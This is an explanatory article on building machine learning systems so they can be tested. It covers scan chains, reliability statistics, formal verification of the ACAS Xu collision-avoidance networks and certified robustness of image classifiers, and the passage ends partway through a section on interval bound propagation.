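# Designing machine learning systems for testability at some cost in capability

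## What makes a system testable, and what that costs

Testability is how easily people can make a system's faults appear and notice them. Two systems that do the same job can differ widely in testability because it depends on their design as well as on the testers' effort. Chip makers have designed for testability for decades, and software engineers later borrowed the idea. Machine learning systems, which learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer writes, are harder to make testable.

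Some builders of machine learning systems have accepted a weaker, slower or more restricted design so that people can check it. For example, an aircraft warning system may choose from only a handful of instructions so that engineers can examine each one. A language model may run more slowly so that the same question always gets the same answer. The capability cost of a design is what the builder gives up in this way.

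### Controllability and observability

Two ideas from control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and other changing systems, explain most of what makes a system testable. *How Testable is Business Software?* (Schrammel, 2020) credits them to the mathematician Rudolf Kalman. A system's state is everything it currently holds that affects what it does next. The system is controllable if someone can steer it into any desired state by choosing its inputs, and observable if someone can work out its state from its outputs. In testing, both are matters of degree. Controllability is how easily a tester can put the system into a chosen state, and observability is how much of its state the tester can see or infer from the outputs. Testers will miss a fault that shows only in a state they cannot reach or that corrupts a value nobody can see.

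Freedman (1991), in *Testability of Software Components*, turned the two ideas into exact conditions for computer programs. He calls a function F observable when F(a) and F(b) can differ only if a and b differ, so that the output depends on the inputs alone. One of his examples, a function that multiplies its input by a variable stored elsewhere in the program, fails this condition. An input of 3 gives 0 when the stored variable is 0, but 6 if something later changes the variable to 2, and a tester who sees only inputs and outputs cannot explain the difference. Freedman calls a function controllable when each value in its declared range of outputs has some input that produces it. A function that returns the remainder after division by 3 but is declared to return any positive integer fails this second condition, because no input makes it return 7.

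The repairs are simple in these cases. The programmer turns the stored variable into an explicit input and narrows the declared range to 0, 1 and 2. Freedman measures the first repair by the number of yes-or-no inputs it adds. If the hidden variables can take |T₁|, |T₂|, … |Tₙ| values, the measure is log₂(|T₁| × |T₂| × … × |Tₙ|). A single hidden 32-bit number scores 32 and multiplies the length of an exhaustive test by 2³², or about 4.3 billion.

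Freedman also ran a small experiment in which eight students translated a text-formatting program and then redesigned it. The four who wrote a testable specification for the redesign spent on average 0.73 times as long on it as on the translation, compared with 0.99 times for the other four. Freedman reports a saving of 27%. The evidence is thin because the students recorded their own hours, and about half of the gap comes from one student in the comparison group, who spent 1.4 times as long on the redesign as on the translation.

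In 1994 the software engineer Robert Binder defined testability in more economic terms, as the relative ease and expense of revealing software faults (reported in Bajeh, 2020). He kept the same two components. In the passage that Schrammel quotes, Binder argues that a tester who cannot control the input cannot know what caused an output, and that one who cannot see the output cannot know how the software component handled the input.

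Schrammel gives the example of a program that marks a product as expired after 30 days. Testing it with the real clock would take a month, so the programmer makes the clock an input, and the test supplies one set to day 31. Much real code doesn't allow this kind of substitution. In an automatic analysis of 40 open-source Java projects totaling around 8 million lines, Schrammel found that 21% of the lines were hard to test in small units. The method tends to miss problems rather than report false ones.

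As Freedman noted, a drawback of opening up a program in this way is that testers may no longer be examining the version that users run.

### Scan chains

Poor controllability can make a chip very slow to test. For example, a chip may contain a counter made of 32 flip-flops, each storing one bit, which together hold a number that rises by one at every tick of the chip's clock. If the count starts at zero, the top bit stays at 0 until the count reaches 2³¹, so a tester who wants to see how the rest of the chip responds when that bit changes must wait 2,147,483,648 ticks. *Design for Testability and Scan*, a set of course notes from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, gives long counters as an example of signals that are difficult to control.

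One remedy is to split the counter. Slides from National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan give the example of a 16-bit counter, which can take 65,536 cycles to test. If the designer splits it into two 8-bit halves and adds a switch that can drive the upper half directly, each half takes 256 cycles, for a total of 512.

A scan chain is a more general remedy. The designer puts a two-way switch in front of every flip-flop. In normal operation, the switch passes on the output of the chip's logic. When the tester turns on a control signal, the switch instead connects the flip-flop to its neighbour's output, so that the flip-flops form a line along which bits move one place per tick. Lawrence (2018) describes the test in *Improving Power, Performance and Area with Test*, a thesis on a graphics processor from the chip designer Arm. The tester shifts a chosen pattern into the line, then returns the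 chip to normal operation for one tick so that the flip-flops capture the logic's response. The tester then turns the control signal back on and shifts the response out for inspection. If the counter's 32 flip-flops form such a chain, the tester can reach any of its 4.3 billion states in 32 shifts, including the one in which the top bit has just changed.

The switches take up space and slow the signals that pass through them. Agrawal and Bushnell (2001), in *Design for Testability (DFT)*, report that scan enlarged a chip with 2,000 logic gates by 16.93% and reduced its clock rate to 0.87 of the original. A better layout cut the size increase to 11.90% and raised the clock rate to 0.91 of the original. On another circuit, scan increased the share of possible faults that tests caught from 70.0% to 99.1%, and reduced the time a computer needed to work out the tests from 5,533 seconds to 5. But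 the tests took longer to run, growing from 414 steps to 105,662, because each pattern has to pass through the chain bit by bit.

Manufacturers adopted scan gradually, amid arguments over chip area and timing, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Scan Compression Is No Longer About Compression*. Tahoori (2010), in *Testing Digital Systems II*, estimates that increasing the Pentium processor's area by 15% would require Intel to build a new multi-billion-dollar factory, at an output of around ten million processors a year.

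Designers can also put only some of the flip-flops in the chain. Lawrence left out about 20% of them, which reduced the area of the logic cells by 0.92% and raised the top speed between flip-flops by 2.09%. Coverage of the most common fault type fell only from 99.75% to 99.68%, but the number of test patterns for that type rose by about a third, and engineers lost some of their ability to debug the finished chip.

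Scan works so well partly because its purpose is narrow. The tester looks for places where a manufactured chip differs from its design, such as a broken connection. A mistake in the design itself would pass, and nearly all software faults are design mistakes.

### What testing from outside can establish

Software does not wear out, so a program's faults are present from the start and cause failures when particular inputs trigger them. The natural way to estimate how often that will happen is to run the program on realistic inputs, without examining its internals, and count the failures. This works for modest reliability targets, but very demanding ones would require an impractical amount of testing.

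Suppose that n independent trials produce no failure. If the true probability of failure per trial is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p ≈ 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons for n above 30. At this level of confidence, a surgeon who has done 300 operations without a certain complication can rule out only rates above 1%.

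The same rule holds for hours of operation if the failure rate is constant. To show a rate below one in a billion per hour, a tester needs about 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take one machine 340,000 years and ten thousand machines running in parallel 34 years. Any change to the software may introduce a new fault, so earlier hours no longer count in full.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show that a failure rate of one in a billion is an ordinary goal for aircraft. Even at that rate, the probability of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years is about 0.1.

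Several shortcuts could reduce the testing needed, but none reduces it enough. One is to start with some confidence in the system instead of none. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, for an observer with no prior opinion who has seen t₀ hours without failure, the probability that the system survives a further t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). Such an observer must therefore see a billion hours without failure to give the system even odds of surviving a billion more. To shorten the test by much, an observer has to start out believing nearly everything the test was supposed to establish.

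Another idea is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, tried this at NASA on data from six programs, with a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. Under their model, one of the programs needed 23 bugs removed to reach the target, and the last bug alone would take 340,000 years to appear. The wait is so long because frequent faults appear early and leave the rare ones behind. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. They also reject the hope of achieving safety by having several independently written programs vote, because experiments found that such programs tend to fail together on difficult inputs.

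Even a long record without failures is evidence of reliability only under the conditions of the test. Littlewood and Strigini insist that the test inputs must be statistically representative of real use, and in 1993 they knew of no method for applying a reliability estimate from one environment to another.

Designers can make a system easier to test by changing the system itself. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) points out that if the relevant inputs number only in the millions, a tester can try all of them, and describes a simple test rig that ran 320 cases per second on each processor core. At that speed, one core would take 52 minutes to test a million inputs, 155 days to test every value of one 32-bit input, and 1.8 billion years to test every combination of two such inputs. When there are too many inputs to try, testers need access to the inside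 of the system, or a design simple enough for formal verification, which is a mathematical proof that a stated property holds for every input in a stated range.

### Why learned systems are harder to test

All of these calculations assume that someone can recognise a failure. A test oracle is whatever is used to judge whether an output is right. For a scan test it is the chip's design, and for a payroll program it may be a clerk with a calculator. Even with conventional software, the oracle can limit how fast testing goes. Butler and Finelli remark that a test often takes much longer than the program takes to produce the answer, because someone or something must judge each answer.

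Learned systems often have no complete oracle, for the same reason that people build them. Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google observed in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) that developers need machine learning in exactly those cases where they cannot express the desired behaviour in program logic without outside data. Nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, for example, so developers check the system against photographs that people have labelled. The labels serve as an oracle only for those photographs. For a task such as summarising a document, where many answers are acceptable, even the labels are a matter of judgement.

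In *Understanding the Complexity and Its Impact on Testing in ML-Enabled Systems*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2023) examined Rasa, a widely used system for building customer-service chatbots, and counted 23 models in 15 learned components. These components belong to six modules, whose tasks include splitting a sentence into words, converting the words to numbers and predicting what the user wants. Rasa's evaluation stage reports performance for only three of the six modules, because the evaluation data contain no correct answers for the other three. They also counted 230 interactions between components and found that the existing tests covered few of them.

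The other difficulty is entanglement. In hand-written software, a programmer can often change one module without changing the others. Sculley and colleagues describe a model with n input signals. If the typical values of one signal shift, training may change the weights the model gives to all the other n − 1. Adding or removing a signal can have the same effect, as can changing the training settings or the selection of data. They named this the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". It also applies to systems that combine several models. Improving one model can make the combined result worse if its remaining errors coincide more often with those of the others. A test result obtained before a change is therefore weak evidence about the system after it, including the parts that nobody meant to change.

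Learned systems differ from written software in degree. Freedman's stored variable is a small case of entanglement in written software. For *Adapting Software Architectures to Machine Learning Challenges*, Serban and Visser (2021) reviewed 42 publications, interviewed ten practitioners and surveyed 48 software architects. They found that old problems such as tight coupling between components remain important in systems with learned parts, alongside new ones such as the need for constant retraining.

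A neural network's internal state is easier to access than a chip's, because developers can read and overwrite every number in the network without a scan chain. But they have no specification for what each number should be, so full access is not enough to reveal a fault.

### Four design choices and their price

Builders who want a learned system that people can test have four main design choices open to them.

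The most familiar way to make a system testable is to build it from separable parts, with a defined kind of information passing from each to the next. A tester can then give a part inputs directly and judge its outputs by a standard specific to that part. In the split counter, testing the halves separately meant adding their numbers of cases instead of multiplying them. However, fixing the format prevents the system from learning to pass other information between its parts, which might have been useful. The parts may also still depend on each other through their training data.

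Builders can also use the same code in every operating mode, such as normal service, backup and test. Faults in code that runs only in an emergency can go undiscovered until the emergency comes, whereas daily use tests shared code. Sharing code also narrows the gap that worried Freedman between the tested version and the deployed one. But the builder gives up a mechanism designed specifically for emergencies, and a fault in the shared code will affect every mode.

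A restricted action space limits the outputs or actions a system can choose from. This eases the counting problem and also the oracle problem, because people can more easily say which of five actions are wrong in a given situation than judge an unlimited range. The system is less capable in situations where the best action is missing from the list.

Deterministic replay re-runs a recorded execution so that every step repeats exactly. Freedman's paper gives an early example of why this is needed. Two database operations run at the same time, and one reads a value while the other is changing it, so the outcome depends on an order of events that the tester did not choose. Freedman's remedy is to fix the order of the operations and, where necessary, to treat the time and the locks on the data as explicit inputs. The same remedy applies to an agent, a language model that acts through tools over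 many steps, but the recording must also include everything the tools returned. Deterministic replay requires extra storage and often slows the system.

Engineers need a common measure to compare how much capability testable designs sacrifice, and there are two. They can hold compute (the amount of calculation used to train or run the system) constant and report how much performance the testable design loses. Or they can hold performance constant and report how much extra compute the testable design needs to match it. Either comparison is only as good as the rival system, because almost any testable design seems to sacrifice little next to a poor alternative.

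The two measures can differ widely for the same design. Suppose a system's error rate is proportional to C⁻ᵃ, where C is the compute and a is a constant that describes how quickly errors fall as compute grows. If the testable design and its rival have the same a, but the testable design makes 5% more errors at equal compute, it needs 1.05 to the power 1/a times as much compute to match its rival. That is 10% more compute if a is 0.5, and 63% more if a is 0.1. If the restriction prevents the system from producing the right answer at all, no amount of compute will close the gap, and engineers can measure the loss only in performance.

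## Aircraft collision avoidance: five possible actions and 45 small networks

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second, it takes seven inputs describing an encounter with another aircraft and issues one of five advisories. Its decision logic is a very large table, which researchers have proposed replacing with 45 small neural networks. These networks have so few inputs and outputs that they are among the easiest learned systems to test, and they have become a standard benchmark for formal verification. Even so, researchers later found collisions that the first proofs had not ruled out.

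### From a table to 45 networks

Five of the seven inputs describe the encounter as seen from above: the distance to the intruder, the direction to it, its heading relative to the aircraft's own, and the speeds of both aircraft. The sixth is the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation, and the seventh is the previous advisory. The system's advisory is either "clear of conflict", which requires no action, or a left or right turn at a weak rate of 1.5 degrees per second or a strong rate of 3 degrees per second.

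The designers modelled encounters as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to each possible next situation with a known probability. They computed a score for every advisory in every situation in advance and stored the scores in a table. In flight, the system finds the table entry nearest to its current situation and picks the advisory with the best score. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that the full table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Removing entries in areas where the scores vary smoothly made it 180 times smaller, but it still exceeded 2 GB, and a version for older aircraft computers would have to fit in about 120 MB. Newer computers have the space, but certifying them for aircraft is slow and expensive.

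Julian and colleagues first trained a single network of about 600,000 parameters, which needed only 2.4 MB, to reproduce the table's scores. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the network had 1.27 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters, compared with 1.55 for the table. They attribute the lower rate to smoother interpolation between the table's entries. But the network took 50 times as long to produce an advisory.

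To recover the speed, they divided the table by previous advisory (5 values) and time until loss of vertical separation (9 values), and trained a separate small network for each of the 5 × 9 = 45 combinations. Only one network has to run in any given situation, and the system became 3% faster than the table. The networks that other researchers later analysed each have 300 hidden neurons in six layers. The split also helped testers, because the work of verifying a network can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

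At first, the small networks had 25% more near collisions than the table, but changes to the training closed the gap. In 10 million simulated encounters, the final networks had 1.45 near collisions per 10,000, compared with 1.47 for the table, although they reversed the direction of a turn 16% more often. On this evidence, the split hardly reduced average performance.

### How Reluplex proves a property

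A system can perform well on average in simulation and still, in rare cases, give a disastrous advisory. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a program of the same name that can prove a statement holds for every input in a continuous range.

Each neuron in these networks computes a weighted sum of its inputs and then applies a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If every neuron were fixed as either on (positive) or off (zero), the network would reduce to linear equations, which a standard algorithm called the simplex method solves quickly. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Reluplex avoids most of the combinations by postponing the choice between on and off for as long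 as possible.

To prove a property, the user asks Reluplex to find an input that violates it. The paper illustrates the search with a toy network that has one input x and two hidden neurons, which receive x and −x. The network's output is the sum of the two neurons' values. The user asks whether some input between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1.

Reluplex represents each neuron by two variables, its value before ReLU and its value after, and temporarily allows them to violate the ReLU relation. All variables start at 0. The output is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5. The output must equal the sum of the neurons, so Reluplex raises the first neuron's "after" value to 0.5. Its "before" value is still 0, which violates ReLU, so Reluplex raises that value to 0.5 too. The "before" value must equal the input, so the input becomes 0.5. The second neuron's "before" value is now −0.5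 and its "after" value is still 0, which satisfies ReLU. Every condition now holds, and Reluplex has found a solution without deciding in advance whether any neuron was on or off.

On a larger network, repairing one neuron often breaks another. Once Reluplex has repaired the same neuron five times, it splits the problem in two, with the neuron on in one branch and off in the other. It also keeps narrowing the range of values each neuron can take. Katz and colleagues often found that once Reluplex had split on about 10% of the neurons, these ranges determined whether the rest were on or off. If every branch ends in a contradiction, no input violates the property, so the property is proved.

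They tested ten properties. The third, for example, holds if "clear of conflict" never has the best score when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and approaching, and both aircraft are flying fast. The times below are totals over all the networks on which Reluplex reached a result.

| Property | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score of "clear of conflict" stays within a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
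| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
| 3. Intruder close ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 7.8 hours |
| 4. Intruder close ahead, moving away more slowly than the aircraft follows: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 3.5 hours |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
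| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after a weak left: weak left or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |
| 9. Intruder nearby after a weak right: strong left | 1 | Proved | 28 hours |
| 10. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 hours |

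Katz and colleagues judged the violations of property 2 acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory. The violation of property 8 was a real fault. Reluplex found an input that confirmed a disagreement between the network and the table, which had also appeared in simulations. The team planned to retrain the network.

Reluplex's proofs could be wrong because it calculates with rounded numbers for speed. Katz and colleagues check the rounding error but state that these checks do not guarantee a correct result. Newer tools have the same problem. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, explain that earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke a property only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both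 could count as correct. The organisers tightened the rule in 2026. They also use the ACAS Xu networks as a benchmark of 186 problems and allow 116 seconds for each, whereas some of the original runs took days.

*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) chose the input ranges automatically. It grouped 2.7 million inputs with known advisories into clusters and used Reluplex to check whether the network gave the same advisory throughout each cluster. It proved 125 regions free of any wrong advisory and another 52 free of particular wrong ones. It also found inputs for which the network wrongly advised a strong right turn instead of "clear of conflict".

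### Collisions that the proofs had not excluded

All ten Reluplex properties are open-loop, meaning that they cover single outputs on given inputs and not how the system's actions change what it sees next. Collisions happen in a closed loop, where each turn changes the geometry of the encounter and therefore the next advisory. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) pointed out that nobody had proved the 45 networks would prevent a collision from every starting position.

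*Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) made such a proof more practical by rounding the inputs to a grid before the network receives them. The network can then receive only a limited number of different inputs, so a tester can run it on all of them. In the paper's version of the problem, one network had 32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 possible inputs. Running a network with seven layers of 100 neurons on every one took 0.87 seconds. ReluVal, a conventional verification program, took 171 seconds to check property 9 alone on the same network. Testing every input with the same software that will fly also removes doubts about rounding errors in the network's arithmetic.

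Rounding added about 2% to the network's running time. It also stopped the network from interpolating between grid points, which Julian and colleagues had credited for its good results compared with the table. Jia and Rinard cite earlier simulations of the table, which rounds in the same way, as evidence that this loss is acceptable.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, extended the method to the closed loop by rounding the state of the whole encounter. They assumed conditions that favour the system, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every advisory instantly and exactly, constant speeds for both aircraft, and an intruder that flies in a straight line. A system that is safe in the real world should certainly be safe under these conditions.

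Their search runs backwards from the collisions. They counted a situation as unsafe if the aircraft were less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation left. They divided all such situations into 1,267,200 cells according to position, speeds, heading, previous advisory, and whether the aircraft had been at the same altitude throughout. The procedure for each cell was as follows:

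1. Calculate exactly which situations one second earlier would lead into the cell if the aircraft followed a given advisory.
2. Round those earlier situations to the grid and run the networks on them, keeping only the ones in which the networks would actually have issued that advisory.
3. Repeat from the remaining situations until none is left, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, where the system is not yet active.

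If no situations remain, the system with rounding can never reach that cell. If the search gets back to 60,760 feet, it has found a path from an ordinary starting position to a collision. Bak and Tran then replayed the path on the original networks without rounding. They halved the grid spacing and searched again if the aircraft missed each other in the replay.

The search usually took less than a minute to find a path that also caused a collision in the original system. In one example, a fast intruder approaches a slow aircraft. The networks advise a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the aircraft cannot get out of the way in time. Bak and Tran suggest a longer range or a sixth advisory meaning "do not turn". In another example, the intruder comes from behind, and the aircraft is already moving clear when the networks advise a turn that takes it back into the intruder's path.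 A third collision develops over 159 seconds. A few seconds before the end, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right, just as the direction to the intruder jumps from −180 to +180 degrees. These are the same direction, but the network receives them as opposite ends of its input range.

The Reluplex proofs are compatible with all of this. Property 3 rules out "clear of conflict" in its range of inputs but allows a turn in either direction, and even the correct turn can come too late for a slow aircraft. Most of the other properties cover small regions or single networks. Only property 8 singles out an intruder behind the aircraft on nearly the same heading, and it applies to one network, which violated it. Open-loop proofs can contribute to a proof of safety, as Păsăreanu and colleagues explain, but someone must also prove that the network's guarantees, combined with the aircraft's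 motion, make the whole system safe.

Random simulation would have found some of the collisions. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters with both aircraft at the same altitude, and found an average of 17 collisions per batch. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, the average was 0.07 per batch, or about one in 21 million encounters. At that rate, a single batch has a 93% chance of containing no collisions. The same-altitude simulations also produced no collision in which the aircraft flew faster than 452 feet per second, while the backward search found one at 882.

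Bak and Tran also used the method to prove that, under their assumptions, the system with rounding always prevents collisions when the aircraft's own speed is between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. For a simplified system with both speeds fixed, their method took 61 seconds, on larger networks, to prove a case that had taken an earlier method 227 hours of processor time. These guarantees apply only to a system that rounds its state in flight.

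Bak and Tran analysed only the networks, so their search does not show whether the networks introduced the fault or copied it from the table. The table may be partly responsible. According to *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024), earlier work had shown that the original proposal for ACAS X, the wider family of systems, was unsafe.

### An exact copy of the table

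In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (April 2026), Boniol, Brunel and colleagues compared five of the 45 networks with the lookup table, entry by entry. The networks matched 92% to 99% of the entries where the table gives "clear of conflict", but only 57% to 70% of those where it gives a turn. An overall average would hide this difference, because "clear of conflict" covers much of the table.

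However, the networks almost certainly learned from a different version of the table. Julian and colleagues used a table with 120 million entries, while the five tables in the 2026 comparison have 449 million in total. The newer tables also have ten values for the time until loss of vertical separation, whereas the networks were built around nine. Boniol and colleagues cite the ACAS Xu standard, *ED-275 Vol. II*, which EUROCAE, the European aviation standards body, published in December 2020, more than three years after Katz and colleagues analysed the networks. The low agreement therefore combines the networks' own errors with later changes to the table. Julian and colleagues found 90% to 94% agreement on turns between their earlier single network and their own table, so the changes could account for much of the gap.

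Boniol and colleagues store the advisories exactly, using binary decision diagrams, which are flow charts of yes-or-no questions about the bits of the input. A diagram stores identical parts only once. For example, the formula "(x and y) or (y and z)" is true when y is true and x or z is also true. A full decision tree for it has seven questions. A diagram that starts with y needs only three, because the formula is false whenever y is false, and z matters only if x is false.

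Each state in an ACAS Xu table takes up 30 bits. For each advisory, Boniol and colleagues build a diagram that is true in exactly those states where the table prescribes that advisory. The diagrams stay small because neighbouring states usually have the same advisory. To preserve this regularity, they encode the states so that consecutive values differ by a single bit. A diagram's size also depends on the order in which it tests the bits. For the table that applies after a strong right turn, automatic reordering cut the diagram from 902,180 nodes to 483,638.

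| | Table | Networks | Decision diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for each previous advisory | 944 MB | 0.5 MB | 1.8 to 2.8 MB |
| Average time on a desktop computer | 123 µs | 1.6 µs | 0.45 µs |
| Longest time on a desktop computer | 7,964 µs | 3,010 µs | 2,640 µs |
| Average time on a small embedded computer | Too large to load | 514 µs | 7.4 µs |
| Advisory scores | Yes | Approximate | No |

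The diagrams are exact and fast, but they save memory partly because they store only the best advisory, while the table stores a score for every advisory. Boniol and colleagues estimate that a table without the extra scores would take about 94 MB. Compared with that table, the diagrams are 34 to 52 times smaller, instead of more than 300 times smaller.

The diagrams lose capability mainly because they omit the scores. When several intruders are nearby, ACAS Xu scores the advisories for each one separately and then combines the scores. Boniol and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams cannot do this, so they work only with a single intruder. Julian and colleagues describe a second use of the scores, which is to handle imperfect sensors. The system considers several possible versions of the current situation and picks the advisory with the best weighted average score. This is also impossible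 if only the best advisory for each situation is available. Adding the scores to the diagrams would take about 15 more bits and make them much larger.

With an exact diagram, a tester can check properties of the table itself. The tester builds a second diagram of the states that would violate a property, then uses a standard operation to find any overlap between the two. Boniol and colleagues report that several of the Reluplex properties fail on the official tables, and ask whether the table or the property should count as correct. The conflict is limited, because properties 5 and 7 fail only for previous advisories to which Katz and colleagues never applied them. Properties 1 and 2 concern the score of "clear of conflict", which the diagrams do not contain, so the 2026 check must have used a different formulation. The other six hold wherever Katz and colleagues had applied them.

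Another option is to keep the network and store its mistakes in a safety net, a small table of the inputs on which the network is wrong, which the system checks before running the network. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) builds such nets for two simplified open-source systems. The networks alone got at least 97% of the table entries right, and with the safety nets they matched the table on every entry. The network and safety net together were almost three orders of magnitude smaller than the table for horizontal advisories, and more than one order smaller for vertical advisories. But the tables in the full standards are up to four orders of magnitude larger than these simplified ones, so the result may not carry over.

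### When testers can try every case

Both the exact diagrams and the safety nets depend on the table being small enough to check completely. Each of the five tables in the 2026 study has 10 values for the time until loss of vertical separation, 41 for distance, 39 for each of the two angles and 12 for each of the two speeds:

10 × 41 × 39 × 39 × 12 × 12 = 89,799,840

At the speed Boniol and colleagues measured for the networks on a desktop computer, running through 90 million states takes about two and a half minutes, and running through all five tables takes 12 minutes. The table gives the expected answer for every state, so it is a complete test oracle for anything meant to replace it. Testers need properties or closed-loop analysis to find mistakes in the table's own advisories, because the table cannot be checked against itself.

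Checking every entry covers real flight only if the system rounds its inputs to the same grid. Otherwise, the network will receive values between the tested points. Christensen and colleagues checked their system point by point, and contrast this with an earlier safety net that used formal verification to cover the regions between points. The earlier study divided the inputs into 304,000 boxes, but considered only one value for the time until loss of vertical separation and one for each speed. Its networks also took up at least 122 MB.

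Halving the grid spacing in all six dimensions would multiply the number of states by 64, to 5.7 billion, and a desktop computer could still run a network on all of them in about two and a half hours. Adding inputs increases the testing time much more. A second intruder would add its own distance, two angles, speed and time until loss of vertical separation, multiplying the original count by 41 × 39 × 39 × 12 × 10, or about 7.5 million. Each table would then have 6.7 × 10¹⁴ states, and the same computer would need 34 years to test them. ACAS Xu avoids this growth by treating each intruder separately and combining the scores, an ability lost in the decision diagrams.

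## Image classifiers trained so that their robustness can be proved

The ACAS Xu networks have so few inputs that a computer can run through all their rounded states in minutes. An image classifier has thousands of inputs, which makes it impossible to try every image. Researchers have instead found ways to train classifiers so that a computer can prove one narrow property, that small changes to an image never alter its label. The proofs succeed for most images the network labels correctly, but it labels fewer images correctly than an ordinary network does.

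### The property

Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, such as dogs and trucks. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 numbers. The classifier computes a score for each category and picks the highest as its label. For a photograph x with the correct label y, the classifier is robust at distance ε if y has the highest score for every image x′ that satisfies

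|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for i = 1, …, 3,072

Colour values normally run from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale them to between 0 and 1. A distance of 2/255 therefore lets each value move up or down by as many as 2 steps, and 8/255 by as many as 8. Even at 2/255, most values have five options, so a photograph with 3,072 values has about 5³⁰⁷², or 10²¹⁴⁷, neighbours.

This property gets around part of the oracle problem. Once a person has labelled a photograph, that label is also the expected answer for all of its neighbours, assuming that such small changes never alter what the photograph shows. Researchers report two figures for each network. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network labels correctly. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier, a program like Reluplex, also proves that the network gives the correct label to every image within the allowed distance.

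As with ACAS Xu, proofs are hard because a verifier may have to consider each ReLU neuron both on and off. It can avoid this for stable neurons, which are always on or always off for the allowed images, but ordinary training does nothing to keep neurons stable. Two networks with identical outputs can differ in how hard they are to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe a tool called ReluSplitter that increases the number of unstable neurons in a network without changing the function it computes, which makes the same property harder to prove.

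A network can also withstand attacks without its robustness being provable. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) used adversarial training on a CNN7, a seven-layer network that is standard in this field. In this method, an attack algorithm alters each training image to mislead the network. At a perturbation size of 2/255, the trained network withstood a strong set of automated attacks on 72% of the test images, but the verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images within its limit of 1,000 seconds.

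### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is a fast way to compute a range that is certain to contain every value a neuron can take. It works through the network one layer at a time and describes each range by its centre c and its radius r. At the input, c is the original colour value and r is ε. A linear layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights W and adds constants b, so the new centre and radius are

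c′ = Wc + b
r′ = |W|r

where |W| is the matrix W without its minus signs. ReLU then turns the range from c′ − r′ to c′ + r′ into the range from max(0, c′ − r′) to max(0, c′ + r′). At the last layer, the method computes the lowest possible margin, meaning the lead of the correct label's score over each other score. If every margin must be positive, the property is proved.

For example, suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.2, and each can change by up to ε = 0.1. One neuron computes 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1. Its centre is 1.4 and its radius is 2 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.5, so its range is 0.9 to 1.9, which ReLU leaves unchanged. A second neuron computes x₁ − 2x₂. Its range is −0.2 to 0.4, which ReLU cuts to 0 to 0.4. If there are only two labels and the margin is the first neuron's value minus twice the second's, the margin is at least 0.9 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.1. Because this is positive, no change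 of up to ε in each input can change the label.

The true minimum is 0.9. IBP gives a much lower bound because it combines the lowest value of one neuron with the highest value of the other, although no single input produces both. At ε = 0.2, the bound falls to −1.0 and the proof fails, even though the true minimum is 0.4 and the property still holds.

The simplest case of this error involves two neurons that carry the same value x. Their difference is always 0. But IBP records only that each lies between x − ε and x + ε, so it gives the difference a range of −2ε to 2ε.

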